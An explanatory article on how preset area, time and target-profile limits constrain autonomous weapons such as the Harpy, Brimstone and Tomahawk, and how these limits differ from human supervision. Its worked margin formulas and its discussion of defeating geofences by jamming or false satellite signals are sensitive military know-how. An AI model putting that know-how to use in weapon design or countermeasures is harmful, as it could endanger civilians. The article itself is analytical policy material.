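# Preset geographic, time and target limits on autonomous weapons

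## What preset limits are and how they differ from watching a weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The people who launch it can still set limits beforehand on where it may act, for how long, and against what kinds of object. The weapon's hardware and software enforce these preset limits without further human input. In real-time oversight, by contrast, a person watches the weapon after launch and receives information in time to stop or redirect it. Armed forces can use either method or both, and governments, lawyers and campaigners disagree about whether preset limits are enough when nobody is watching the weapon.

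A loitering munition is a small uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead. It circles over an area while its sensors search, then dives into the target it finds. Suppose a commander launches one to search a single area, for one hour, for air-defence radars only. The area is a geographic limit, which the munition's software holds as a geofence, a boundary in coordinates that the munition must stay inside or outside. The hour is a time limit, which here caps the loiter time, or how long the munition may circle and search. The restriction to air-defence radars is a target limit. The munition applies it through a target profile, the set of sensor readings that it treats as a target, which here are the radio emissions of particular radars.

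The Harpy, an anti-radar munition from Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), comes close to this example. IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) describes it as a fully autonomous weapon that searches for, identifies and attacks enemy radars. Gregory Allen explains how it works in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Harpy circles over a region for up to nine hours, compares the emissions it picks up with an onboard library of enemy radars, homes in on a match and attacks.

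IAI advertises that crews can launch the munition without prior intelligence on the target's location. The commander in the example therefore knows the area, the hour and the class of object, but not which radar the munition will strike, or exactly where and when. This is central to the concerns of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that works to strengthen the laws of war. Its position on autonomous weapons stressed that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the attack (ICRC, 2021). A tighter limit reduces the range of possible attacks, but the match between sensor readings and the target profile still determines which one happens.

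### Who decides what, from planning to the end of a mission

Planners first choose the area, the period and the target profile, using what they know about the enemy and about whatever else is in the area. A crew launches the munition, which flies to the area and searches. If a sensor reading matches the profile, the munition attacks. If the set period ends first, a fail-safe mechanism ends the mission, for example by destroying the munition or sending it back to a set place. The points at which people make decisions in this sequence depend on how the force operates the weapon.

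| Stage | Remote control | Operator supervision | Preset limits alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | People choose the mission and often the target | People choose area, time and target profile, and assign a supervisor | People choose area, time and target profile |
| Launch | A person launches the weapon | A person launches the weapon and activates its search | A person launches the weapon and makes the last human decision |
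| Search | A person studies the sensor feed and picks a target | The weapon searches; a person watches and can redirect it | The weapon searches; nobody can intervene |
| Attack | A person orders each strike | The weapon attacks unless a person stops it in time | The weapon attacks a match inside its area and period |
| End of mission | A person ends the mission | The mission ends at the limit, or earlier if a person aborts it | The mission ends at the limit |

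With preset limits alone, the decision to launch is also the decision to attack. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, therefore dates the attack from activation. From that moment, anything in the area that fits the profile is in danger, even if the sensors have not yet detected it. Under another interpretation, the attack starts only when the weapon detects or selects a target. If the attack starts at activation, the commander in the example has to judge at launch everything that may happen over the following hour.

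Military writers place a human "in the loop" if he or she directly controls the selection and attack of targets, and "on the loop" if he or she supervises and can step in. Boulanin and colleagues build on a finer scale from Daniele Amoroso and his co-authors, which runs from most to least involvement:

- the operator deliberates about the target before every use of force;
- the weapon system offers a list of targets and the operator picks from it;
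- the system picks the target and the operator must approve the attack;
- the system picks the target and attacks, and the operator can only override or cancel.

A weapon under preset limits alone lies beyond the end of this scale, since nobody is there to cancel.

Boulanin and colleagues argue that if operators merely rubber-stamp a weapon's calculations, the weapon is in effect autonomous, even though it passes for remote-controlled. US diplomats made a similar point in the UN expert talks on autonomous weapons but drew a different lesson. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes their statement that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve strikes exercises little judgment, whereas people can also exercise judgment through automation. On the US view, a carefully drawn preset limit may reflect more human judgment than a hurried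 approval. This is a fair argument against bad supervision, but a weaker one against supervision by someone who has time and clear information.

Forces can combine preset limits with human supervision. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) describes a sister munition to the company's Harpy that also searches a designated area, for up to nine hours, but has an electro-optic seeker and a remote operator who can abort the attack. IAI lists both fully autonomous and man-in-the-loop operation for the smaller Mini Harpy, which suggests that the degree of human involvement can be a setting rather than a fixed property of the aircraft. Many current loitering munitions reportedly need an operator's approval before they strike. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) connects this practice with the number and variety of civilians and civilian objects on land, where uncertainty about the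 time and place of a strike matters most.

Oversight requires constant awareness of the situation and enough time to intervene, according to Boulanin and colleagues. A second drone may show the commander everything in the search area, but the commander cannot intervene if the munition accepts no abort command.

### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09 or the Directive, gives the official US definitions of these categories. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets by itself after activation. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is also autonomous but is designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of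 targets, that an operator has selected.

The Department of Defense counts a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flight of aircraft as a specific group, but not a general class of targets or even a single model of tank. "Air-defence radars in this area" is a class, so the munition in the example is autonomous no matter how small the area or how short the search. Tight preset limits may make an autonomous weapon safer, but they do not make it semi-autonomous.

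If the operator selects one radar at a known site and fires a missile that homes in on it, the weapon is semi-autonomous, even if the missile locks on only after launch. This holds provided that the crew's tactics and procedures maximise the probability that only the selected target is within the seeker's reach when the seeker switches on. Soldiers call such a missile "fire and forget". IAI uses the same phrase for the Harpy, so the label does not show whether a person chose the target.

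### Why armed forces want limits that work without a radio link

Supervision depends on a communication link that carries sensor data to the operator and commands back to the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues advise planners to expect that an adversary may jam this link, making both remote control and supervision impossible. They conclude that the weapon then needs other controls, such as a restricted target type and a fail-safe mechanism. The problem is especially serious for anti-radar munitions because they are designed to work in defended airspace. IAI, for example, markets the Harpy as a means of creating a safe corridor inside enemy airspace.

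Distance can degrade the link between an operator and a weapon even when nobody jams it. A distant weapon may need relays, and each adds delay. The delay between the operator's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the link and the data it carries, and control becomes less direct as the delay grows.

The oldest reason is speed, because a ship under attack from many missiles at once may have too little time for a person to identify, choose and fire at each of them. Armoured vehicles face the same problem with anti-tank rockets. Their active protection systems function autonomously, and the crew's role is to switch them off when the surroundings make their use dangerous.

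Then there are numbers. The robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke proposed a formula for safe staffing, which Boulanin and colleagues reproduce:

N<sub>h</sub> = N<sub>v</sub> + N<sub>p</sub> + 1

Here N<sub>h</sub> is the number of people needed, N<sub>v</sub> the number of vehicles and N<sub>p</sub> the number of payloads on them, and the extra person is a safety officer. One munition with one payload needs three people. The reference service Military Periscope describes the Harpy system as designed to operate several aircraft at once over one target area, and ten of them with one payload each would need 21 people. Armed forces may well use fewer. Still, the number of supervisors needed grows with every munition in the air, while planners can load the same preset limits into ten munitions almost as easily as into one.

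Jamming and extreme speed are the strongest of these four reasons because they can make oversight impossible, at least for a time. Distance and large numbers of weapons more often make it slow or expensive, and a force can address both with better links, more staff or fewer launches.

### Where preset limits sit among the means of control

Boulanin and colleagues sort human control over autonomous weapons into three groups. Control over the weapon's parameters of use covers the type of target, the area and duration of operation, the weapon's effects, and fail-safe mechanisms that stop, destroy or recall the weapon when it leaves its bounds or malfunctions. To control the environment, commanders pick a place without civilians or keep civilians out with exclusion zones, barriers and warnings. Control through human–machine interaction covers supervision, the power to veto the weapon's actions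 or deactivate it, and the training that makes both useful.

Preset limits belong mostly to control over parameters, but this category overlaps with control over the environment. Boulanin and colleagues list strict limits of time and space under the latter as well, because such limits can help keep a weapon away from civilians. A geofence around an empty stretch of desert restricts the weapon and also ensures a suitable environment, whereas one of the same size around a town restricts the weapon just as tightly but does not protect the people inside it.

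Limits of this kind are established practice. *Autonomous weapons are already here* (World Economic Forum, 2017) summarises the findings of SIPRI researchers, who in 2017 knew of only one offensive type of weapon able to acquire and engage targets on its own. This was the loitering weapon, whose loiter time, area and category of target people set in advance. Most other autonomous weapons were defensive. Stop Killer Robots point out that many of these stood in one place beside their operators and had fixed target profiles. Their fixed position largely limited the area they could attack. Newer systems cover larger areas for longer and may use more complex or changeable profiles, so their geographic limits have to be set in software.

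Experts disagree about how far users can rely on preset limits. Boulanin and colleagues doubt that controls on parameters alone could ensure compliance with the law of war, because most combat situations change quickly, and they expect nearly every use to need all three kinds of control. They allow a narrow exception for weapons that attack only objects, where limits on the weapon and control of the environment together give the user enough certainty that no protected person is at risk. Some of the experts they consulted were more confident in the technology and thought users would need less control during an attack as weapons become more sophisticated.

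Whether a weapon stays inside a preset limit is a separate question from whether the limit restricts the right thing. The first question is technical. If an enemy feeds false satellite signals to the munition in the example, its software may compute a position inside the geofence while the munition flies outside it. Even if the munition keeps to its area and time window and strikes a real air-defence radar, it may still kill people in the houses next door, because a target profile based on radio emissions contains no information about people near the radar.

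Preset limits may not prevent an attack that a human watching the weapon would stop. Suppose a column of refugees halts beside the radar in the fortieth minute of the search. A supervisor with a video feed and an abort command might be able to call off the attack, if he or she is paying attention. With preset limits alone, the munition attacks because the position, time and radar emission still match what the planners entered before launch.

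## Geographic limits: how a geofence confines a weapon and how it fails

The munition in the example can leave its search area if any of five parts fails: the stored boundary, the estimate of the munition's own position, the test of whether that position is inside the boundary, the margin for error, or the action to take at the edge. Weapon makers publish little about these parts, and one of the clearest public accounts comes from civil aviation. *Safeguard*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes a device they built at NASA's Langley Research Center to keep small drones inside permitted airspace.

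### The five working parts

Before the flight, the operator loads the boundary into Safeguard as a list of corner points, which straight lines join into a polygon. Each flight has one region that the drone must stay inside and may have many that it must stay out of, so an operator could permit a district and exclude a hospital within it. If someone enters a corner's latitude wrong by one-hundredth of a degree, that corner moves by about 1.1 km, and the software enforces the misplaced boundary as strictly as the correct one. Young and colleagues therefore handle the coordinates like an airliner's navigation data, under standards that require a record of every change and confidence that the data apply to the period of use.

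Most small drones estimate their position with a satellite receiver, which uses the US Global Positioning System (GPS) or a similar network, and an inertial measurement unit, which senses the aircraft's motion with accelerometers and gyroscopes. Safeguard does not rely on the drone's own estimate. In the tests, a network of small ground transmitters gave it a second source of position data, independent of GPS.

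The software then checks whether the estimated position is inside each polygon. One method, ray casting, draws a line outwards from the drone and counts how often it crosses the boundary. The drone is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even. Another method counts how many times the boundary winds around the drone's position. Safeguard runs both. Its developers also used formal methods, which prove mathematically that an algorithm meets its specification, and in doing so found awkward shapes that the algorithms had to handle.

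Safeguard calculates ε, the greatest distance the drone could travel after a shutdown, and places a "terminate" boundary that far short of the true limit. A warning boundary lies further back, at ε multiplied by ρ, a factor greater than 1 that the operator can adjust. Both boundaries move away from the true limit as the drone speeds up. At the warning boundary, the device signals the autopilot, which can turn the drone around. If the drone flies on to the terminate boundary, the designers assume it is out of control, and a separate mechanism cuts the motors or releases a parachute.

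In ordinary commercial drones, including those with no-fly zones built in by the manufacturer, the geofence usually runs on the same processor and operating system as the autopilot, so one software failure can disable both. Safeguard is a separate device that limits what the autopilot can do. It is much simpler than the autopilot, so engineers can check it more thoroughly.

Choosing what to do at the edge of a geofence is harder for a weapon than for a small drone. A small drone that loses power drops a few kilograms of plastic and batteries, but a munition comes down with its warhead. The munition could instead turn back, disarm its warhead and crash, or destroy itself in the air, and each option needs a different amount of room. Without air resistance, a munition that loses power at 50 m/s and a height of 500 m would travel about another 500 m before hitting the ground. It could turn around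 in about half that distance.

### Fences on the vehicle, the target and the explosion

A geofence that only keeps the aircraft inside an area does very little to confine a drone's missiles, since the drone can stay inside and fire at a target several kilometres outside. It does more to confine a loitering munition, which has to fly to its target, but only if the limit still applies during the final dive. If the software enforces the boundary only while the munition searches, the munition may detect a radar outside the area and leave to hit it.

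A fence on the target's position rules out attacks on objects outside the area, wherever the weapon is. The weapon calculates the target's position by adding a measured direction and distance to its own position, and errors in these measurements make the result less certain than its own position. A one-degree error in direction misplaces a target 3 km away by about 50 m. Anti-radar seekers have particular difficulty because a radio emission gives them mainly a direction, so they have to infer the distance.

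A fence on the effects limits where blast and fragments may reach. If the warhead is dangerous out to 50 m and a radar stands 20 m inside the line, an accurate hit endangers people up to 30 m outside it. Planners can prevent this by allowing attacks only on targets that are inside the line by at least 50 m plus a margin for error in the target's position. None of these fences protects civilians who enter the area after launch.

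### How wide the margin has to be

For a munition that flies straight at the boundary, a simple estimate of the margin is:

margin = v·t + v² / (g tan φ) + e + r

Here v is the speed, t the delay before the turn begins, g the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), φ the bank angle, e the navigation error and r the radius of the weapon's effects. The second term is the radius of a level turn, which is how far an aircraft heading directly for the fence moves forward before it is flying parallel to the fence.

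The figures below are for a hypothetical weapon with a delay of 1 second, a navigation error of 30 m and an effect radius of 50 m.

| Part of the margin | 50 m/s, 45° bank | 50 m/s, 60° bank | 100 m/s, 45° bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction delay | 50 m | 50 m | 100 m |
| Turning radius | 255 m | 147 m | 1,019 m |
| Navigation error | 30 m | 30 m | 30 m |
| Effect radius | 50 m | 50 m | 50 m |
| Total | about 385 m | about 277 m | about 1,199 m |

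Most of the margin is room to turn, which grows with the square of the speed, so a munition that flies twice as fast needs about three times the margin. In a square 2 km across, a margin of 385 m on every side leaves an inner square 1.23 km across, or 38% of the area, in which the munition can fly freely. The same margin leaves no free area in a square less than 770 m across. A commander who wants a very small fenced area therefore needs a slower or more agile weapon.

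The 30 m margin has to be close to the largest error that the planners expect, since a margin based on the average error is too small whenever the actual error is worse. The formula also leaves out wind. A steady wind of 10 m/s towards the fence would add roughly 95 m in the first case. Young and colleagues are still exploring how to use forecasts to assume the worst likely wind speed and direction before a flight, and they suggest that operators may have to ground drones when the wind exceeds a threshold.

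### What NASA's drone tests found

Young and colleagues tested Safeguard on an eight-rotor drone over the Langley campus, often close to buildings that weakened GPS reception. In one series of tests, the device only recorded its own signals while the drone repeatedly crossed the edge of a rectangular area. It gave no false alarms and missed no crossings.

In a harder test, the drone flew at 8 m/s and a height of 30 m along a street towards an intersection the testers had marked as forbidden. Safeguard's warning made it stop and back away. It approached twice more, more slowly each time, and the warnings came closer to the forbidden zone because the buffer shrinks as speed falls. The testers then simulated an autopilot failure in which the drone did not respond to any commands, including the warning. It flew on to the terminate boundary, where Safeguard triggered a landing before the drone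 reached the intersection.

These results support the basic design, though the conditions were mild. The drone was slow, nobody was trying to mislead its sensors, and the prototype's hardware was not yet rugged. In many of the tests, the team also landed the drone instead of cutting its power, to avoid damaging it, so those flights gave little information about how far a drone falls when its motors stop. In later work, NASA (2020) deliberately brought down two drones to measure their fall, because uncertainty about the fall path requires a wider buffer.

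NASA has since extended the idea from fixed boundaries to changing risks. Ancel (2024) describes flights of small drones whose safety system is again independent of the autopilot but also assesses risk during the flight. Either the automation or a pilot can carry out the emergency action, so the engineers kept a human option even with a reliable onboard monitor.

### When satellite signals fail or mislead

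Jamming drowns out the satellite signal so the receiver cannot compute a position, while false signals make it compute a wrong one. Young and colleagues also list weak signals and reflections from buildings among the causes of error, and conclude that the sensors on a typical small drone are too unreliable for safety-critical use.

A munition that loses the satellite signal can fall back on inertial navigation, which tracks its movement from the last known position by adding up the accelerations it measures. Measurement errors add up too, so a constant accelerometer error b produces a position error of ½bt² after a time t. If b is one-thousandth of g, again for illustration, the position is off by about 18 m after one minute, 440 m after five and 1.8 km after ten. The drift therefore exceeds the whole 385 m margin within five minutes.

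Better instruments drift far more slowly. A common rule of thumb for the inertial systems on large aircraft is about one nautical mile (1.85 km) per hour. Young and colleagues note that designers of small drones usually choose cheaper, lighter units with lower performance. Even at the aircraft rate, a Harpy circling for its full nine hours would build up a position error of more than 16 km if it had no other source of position.

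While this happens, the inside-or-outside test still gives a clear answer, but for a position that may be wrong. One remedy is to widen the margin as the uncertainty grows, which shrinks the permitted area from the edges until no room is left and the mission has to end. Launch engineers use a cruder version called "green time", the period for which a rocket can safely fly without valid tracking data. A munition with no navigation at all, 2 km from the nearest edge and with a margin of 385 m, would have a green time of 32 seconds, assuming the worst case in which it flies directly at the fence at 50 m/s.

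False signals are more dangerous than jamming because the data look valid and so don't trigger a green-time rule. The software can compare the satellite position with the inertial estimate or another source, which exposes a large disagreement, but a small one may look like ordinary drift. Safeguard's second source needed nearby ground transmitters, which an attacking force will rarely have in enemy territory. A munition might compare camera images or the shape of the terrain with a stored map, but darkness, featureless ground or recent destruction can make the match unreliable.

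If planners program a munition to abort when it loses its navigation signal, the enemy can stop the attack with a jammer. They can let the munition continue instead, but the geofence becomes less reliable the longer the signal is lost. Forces that choose preset limits because they expect jamming have the strongest reason to let it continue, but their geofences will be least reliable under jamming.

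### Brimstone's programmed search area

The makers of Brimstone, a British air-launched missile for use against armoured vehicles, set a geographic limit in another way, by restricting where its seeker searches. *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), a briefing to a US industry association, lists the data for an attack: the target's latitude, longitude and altitude, the distances at which the missile starts and stops searching, the distance at which it destroys itself, and the attack mode.

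The missile begins searching only when it reaches the start distance from the aircraft. Its radar sweeps the ground ahead and to the sides, and software detects and classifies possible targets. If the missile acquires one, it tracks and attacks it. Otherwise it stops searching at the stop distance and destroys itself further on. CSIS calls the programmed area a "kill box" and says crews use this mode against vehicles beyond the aircraft's line of sight. According to the trade publication Army Technology, the delayed start helps limit collateral damage. It would allow a missile to pass over friendly troops or a village before searching for targets.

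A limit on the search can be tighter than one on the flight path because the missile does not have to turn. The calculation therefore omits the turning radius, its largest term earlier, but still includes the reaction delay, navigation error and effect radius. The delay still matters because Brimstone cruises at supersonic speed and covers roughly 300 m or more every second. A short flight leaves little time for inertial drift.

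Mulholland describes three ways to attack with several missiles. In a point attack, they all search the same area. In a column attack, each engages a different vehicle, chosen by its place in the line. In an area attack, 3 to 12 missiles each generate their own search area from the target position, the weapon number and the order of release. This saves the pilot of a fast jet a lot of work, but an error in the target position would shift every search area.

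The Royal Air Force fired 22 Brimstone missiles in its evaluation trials and 21 hit, across all attack modes and against stationary and moving targets. This is good evidence that Brimstone can find and hit targets inside a programmed area, but weaker evidence that its limits work. The hit rate does not show whether a missile with no valid target would reliably stop searching and destroy itself, or whether it would ignore a civilian lorry in that area.

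Current versions of Brimstone also give crews an alternative to the box. MBDA's datasheet, *Brimstone* (2023), lists modes for laser guidance, in which the missile follows a laser spot on the target, for combined laser and radar guidance, and for fire-and-forget attacks on several targets at once. For fast-moving targets in cluttered surroundings, MBDA specifies the combined mode, in which someone must point a laser at the chosen vehicle.

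### How onboard systems replaced the launch safety officer

The best evidence that onboard limits can replace a human monitor comes from US space launches. A rocket that goes off course can threaten towns, so safety officers traditionally followed each flight from the ground and could order its destruction. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo*, Colonel Pat Youngson, safety chief of the unit that runs the Cape Canaveral range, described a room full of people at consoles, the "man in the loop", who would "turn a key and destroy the rocket".

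According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*, officers had 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide whether to destroy a rocket, and the pressure could lead them to destroy one unnecessarily. There was also a financial motive. Herman's official account, *Air Force Eastern Range innovates, expedites access to space*, points to ageing equipment and to a staff that was shrinking while the number of launches held steady or rose.

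An autonomous flight safety system moves the decision into the rocket. Herman reports that such a system first flew from the Eastern Range on 19 February 2017, on a SpaceX Falcon 9. Defense Daily reports that a 2019 memorandum by General John Raymond gave launch companies on the two main US ranges until 1 October 2025 to switch to these systems. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, has approved them for rockets from SpaceX, Rocket Lab and Virgin Orbit.

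#### Rules and redundancy

People still write the rules. Simpson, in *Autonomous Flight Safety System*, describes a NASA prototype whose rules come from range safety officials, who fix them for each flight profile before launch. The main types are:

- a threshold rule, for when a value such as speed passes its limit;
- a boundary rule, for when the rocket's position or predicted impact point leaves its corridor or enters an exclusion zone;
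- a gate rule, which checks whether the rocket has crossed a line between two points, or is ahead of or behind a line that moves during the flight;
- the green-time rule, for when valid tracking data stop.

The predicted impact point is where the rocket would come down if its thrust ended at that moment. Limiting this point serves the same purpose as a geofence on a weapon's effects, because a rocket inside its corridor can already be on course to hit a town outside it. Officials can make one rule depend on another, and a rocket that breaks a rule need not be destroyed.

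Several processors apply the rules separately, using data from redundant satellite and inertial sensors. A hardware circuit counts their votes on whether to arm and fire the destruct charges, and treats a tie as a decision to fire. The designers knew of no single fault that could set off the charges by accident, but they found single faults that could block the firing command, so the design needs two firing circuits in parallel. Another circuit, independent of the processors, detects software crashes by monitoring a regular pulse from the software.

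#### Reliability and record

The US Code of Federal Regulations (2011) sets a demanding standard for these systems. It requires a predicted reliability of 0.999 at a 95% confidence level, which means no more than one expected failure in a thousand uses. The ground equipment that a human officer uses to send a destruct command must meet the same figure and have no single point of failure, according to the copy of the rules on CustomsMobile. The figure does not include the chance that the officer makes a mistake.

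Engineers cannot realistically prove such a figure by testing whole systems, since it would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. They rely on component data and analysis of how faults combine. Newer FAA rules, described in a Federal Register notice (2025), distinguish "highly reliable" safety systems from a "reduced reliability" class with its own requirements.

NASA's prototype went through 20 core simulations of failures such as a tumbling rocket or a complete loss of data, and then tests in a van, a light aircraft and two rockets. On the first rocket, in 2006, all the rules worked as expected, but one type of GPS receiver lost its signal at ignition and never regained it. For the second rocket, a SpaceX Falcon 1 in 2007, planners drew an exclusion zone that a normal flight would enter. The rules worked again, and both processors issued the destruct command on entry and cancelled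 it on exit, but faulty GPS data led one of them to register the end of the first stage's burn too early.

The most serious public failure came in April 2023, on the first flight of SpaceX's Starship with its Super Heavy booster. The rocket left its expected path and the onboard system issued a destruct command, but the vehicle broke up only after an "unexpected delay" (FAA, 2023). Elon Musk estimated that the destruction took nearly a minute (Fortune, 2023), and he is also reported as saying that the command itself came some 40 seconds late (Insurance Journal, 2023). According to the FAA's letter, however, the delay came after the system had activated, which suggests that the system detected the problem but its explosives worked too slowly. In 40 seconds, the munition in the example would fly 2 km, about five times its margin.

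SpaceX upgraded and requalified the system. On Starship's second flight, in November 2023, the system detected a rule violation in the upper stage and destroyed the vehicle. Regulators treated the first failure as a reason to fix the onboard system and did not abandon automation.

### Why a rocket range is easier than a battlefield

Launch authorities close the sea and airspace under a rocket's path before liftoff. If the rocket is destroyed in flight, most of the debris falls where nobody should be. When a munition destroys itself over a town, the area below has not been cleared. An armed force may be able to clear a training area or a stretch of sea, but it rarely controls who is present in enemy territory.

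The two tasks also require different information. The officer at Cape Canaveral had to judge whether a rocket was heading somewhere dangerous, and position and speed data are mostly enough to judge that. An onboard computer gets the same data sooner and needs no radio link. A munition's supervisor also has to notice people near the target, like the refugees beside the radar in the earlier example. Even for rockets, Simpson wrote that the system "needs to 'emulate a Range Safety officer's mind'" and that requirements for this did not yet exist.

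The consequences of an error also differ. On an uncrewed launch, a needless destruct command destroys a rocket and its payload, so designers can let a tied vote trigger destruction. For crewed launches, NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) explains that the agency must add crew-safety requirements and certify each flight, even where the software comes from uncrewed missions. With a munition, either the attack or the emergency action might kill people below, so designers cannot assume that destroying it is the safe choice.

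Finally, a rocket range has no adversary, so the reliability rules deal with faults that occur by chance, and engineers can estimate how often these happen from component data. An enemy who jams or falsifies a munition's navigation signals chooses when the fault occurs and can affect every munition in the area at once. A second receiver of the same kind offers little protection, because the same interference reaches both.

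## Time limits: mission clocks, loiter time and ageing information

An enemy who jams satellite signals can defeat a geofence, but a timer needs no outside signal. A cheap quartz oscillator, like the one in a wristwatch, might run fast or slow by 50 parts per million, or less than two seconds over nine hours. The harder decisions are what the timer should measure and what the weapon should do when time runs out.

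### Four clocks in one mission

| Clock | What starts it | What ends it | What the weapon can do at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed window | The weapon reaches a set time or distance after launch | A set time passes | Make its warhead safe, then return or crash without exploding |
| Loiter time | The weapon enters its search area | The weapon attacks, or the search period ends | Return, land or destroy itself |
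| Age of target information | A sensor or observer last sees the target | The information reaches a set maximum age before an update arrives | Break off the search, or ask an operator for new data if it has a link |
| Authority to attack | The commander's order takes effect | The order expires, or a ceasefire begins | Disarm or shut down, if planners built the expiry into a timer |

Armed time and loiter time can differ, since a munition may fly for an hour before it arms. A set distance can also determine when a weapon becomes active. The German Wren torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 metres before its acoustic seeker switched on, according to *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015).

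Authority to attack can end because of events far from the weapon. Suppose a ceasefire begins at 18:00 and a munition with no abort link can fly for nine hours. The crew must either launch it before 09:00 or set a timer that disarms it by 18:00. If negotiators agree to the ceasefire only after launch, the timer will have been set without taking it into account.

Each action a weapon can take when its mission clock runs out has a drawback. A munition that returns needs a fuel reserve, which shortens its search, and its crew must be willing to receive an unused warhead. A disarmed munition that crashes leaves explosives on the ground, while one that destroys itself in the air scatters fragments. Shutting down suits a weapon already resting on the ground or the seabed, but someone must still find and remove it.

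### How a commander's information goes out of date

A geofence keeps the search area the same size throughout a mission, while the commander's knowledge of what is inside it gets steadily less reliable. Suppose a patrol aircraft sees an enemy warship and then loses sight of it. The ship can travel at 30 knots, or about 56 km/h, in any direction. If v is its speed and t the time since the sighting, the ship is somewhere in a circle of area:

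A = π(vt)²

The circle covers about 270 km² after 10 minutes, 2,400 km² after 30 minutes and 9,700 km² after an hour. Doubling the age of the information quadruples the area to search. These figures are the worst case, because a coastline or a known destination would rule out part of the circle.

The same arithmetic applies to civilians moving towards a fixed target. Someone walking at 5 km/h can reach a radar within an hour from up to 5 km away. If planners see nobody within 1 km of the radar, they can rule out the arrival of people on foot for only 12 minutes, and of a car at 60 km/h for only one minute. In the earlier example, the refugees who stopped beside the radar in the fortieth minute could have been more than 3 km away at launch, so even a careful check beforehand might have missed them.

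### The Tomahawk anti-ship missile

The US Navy's Tomahawk anti-ship missile (TASM), which entered service in the early 1980s, had to find ships that could move during its flight. It had a range of 460 km and flew at 880 km/h, according to *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, an entry in an online directory of US missiles. A flight to full range therefore took just over half an hour. The crew fired the missile in the general direction of the target. It began to weave from side to side some distance short of the ship's expected position, using one sensor to detect enemy radar emissions and its own radar to find and lock on to a ship.

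If the missile had found nothing by the end of its outward flight, it began a wider search. Robert Work, US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that this search was meant to cover the area the ship could have reached at maximum speed since launch.

A single missile may be unable to search that area fast enough. If its seeker sweeps a strip 10 km wide, a figure assumed for illustration, it covers about 147 km² a minute. Thirty minutes after the sighting, the circle that could contain a 30-knot ship is growing by about 162 km² a minute, so the missile cannot search all of it. It may still find the ship if the crew guessed the ship's course well. The missile also needs fuel for the search, so it cannot use its full range to reach the area.

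CIMSEC (2024), a maritime security forum, is more optimistic about the search problem. It argues that planners should compare the circle with the area a whole salvo can sweep, because seekers working side by side can cover it effectively. With the same assumed strip width, six or seven missiles abreast could cross the circle in about four minutes. Doubling a missile's speed would also help, because it would arrive in half the time and have a circle a quarter of the area to search. Both changes make a missile more likely to find the warship, but neither helps it distinguish the warship from a merchant ship, and a wider sweep may take in more merchant ships.

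The Navy never used the TASM in combat and withdrew it in the 1990s (in 1994, according to Seaforces Online's *RGM-109 Tomahawk UGM TLAM*). According to the U.S. Naval Institute, its career was short because the fleet could not yet identify and target ships several hundred miles away, and because a fast ship could move a long way while the subsonic missile was in flight. This explanation does not include a legal objection to autonomous search.

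The Navy is now returning to the anti-ship role with missiles that can receive new information in flight. The U.S. Naval Institute describes a later land-attack Tomahawk that can loiter near emerging targets and be retargeted over a two-way satellite link. DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, reports that the Navy is developing a Maritime Strike Tomahawk as part of a modernisation that also upgrades the missile's communications. US forces may already have used the Maritime Strike version against Iran. In *Iran conflict 2026* (2026), the defence publisher Janes identified a missile in a US military photograph as possibly this version. A fresh sighting sent over the link resets the age of the target information almost to zero, but if an enemy jams the link, the information starts to age again.

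### The Harpy's long wait

The Harpy searches for any enemy radar that switches on, whereas the TASM searches for one ship that somebody has already seen. Published figures for the Harpy's endurance differ widely. CSIS gives nine hours, as does a vendor's product page, Palladyne AI's *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*. Scharre and Horowitz calculated at least 2.7 hours from a range of 500 km and a top speed of 185 km/h. Differences between versions may explain part of the gap, as the weapons database Deagel reports that an upgraded version introduced in 2016–2017 has a longer endurance. IAI's 2025 brochure advertises "extended loitering capability" but gives no hours.

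Scharre and Horowitz compare the Harpy with the US High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile (HARM), which also homes in on radars but stays in the air for only about four and a half minutes. They argue that a loitering munition's sensor and software may be no more sophisticated than a guided missile's. The chief technical differences are flight time and the area covered. A crew has to fire HARM at a particular radar, because otherwise the missile would probably run out of fuel before finding one. Because a Harpy can fly for longer, it can wait for a radar to switch on, and the weapon rather than the crew selects the target.

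Weapons with short flights can still endanger civilians. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* points out that nobody controls a radar-homing missile after launch, even if the radar is on top of a school or hospital. But far less can change around a radar during a flight of four and a half minutes than during one of nine hours. A crew might launch a Harpy at 04:00, when a school beside the radar is empty, and the munition could still be searching at noon, when pupils are there.

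IAI's public description of the Harpy does not explain what the aircraft does if no radar switches on, which makes the weapon's time limit hard to judge from public information.

The smaller Mini Harpy has a published endurance of 120 minutes. Like most published figures, this is how long the aircraft can fly, not how long a commander would let it search. In Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*, an IAI executive said the aircraft waits in the air for targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises that it can suppress an area "for long duration".

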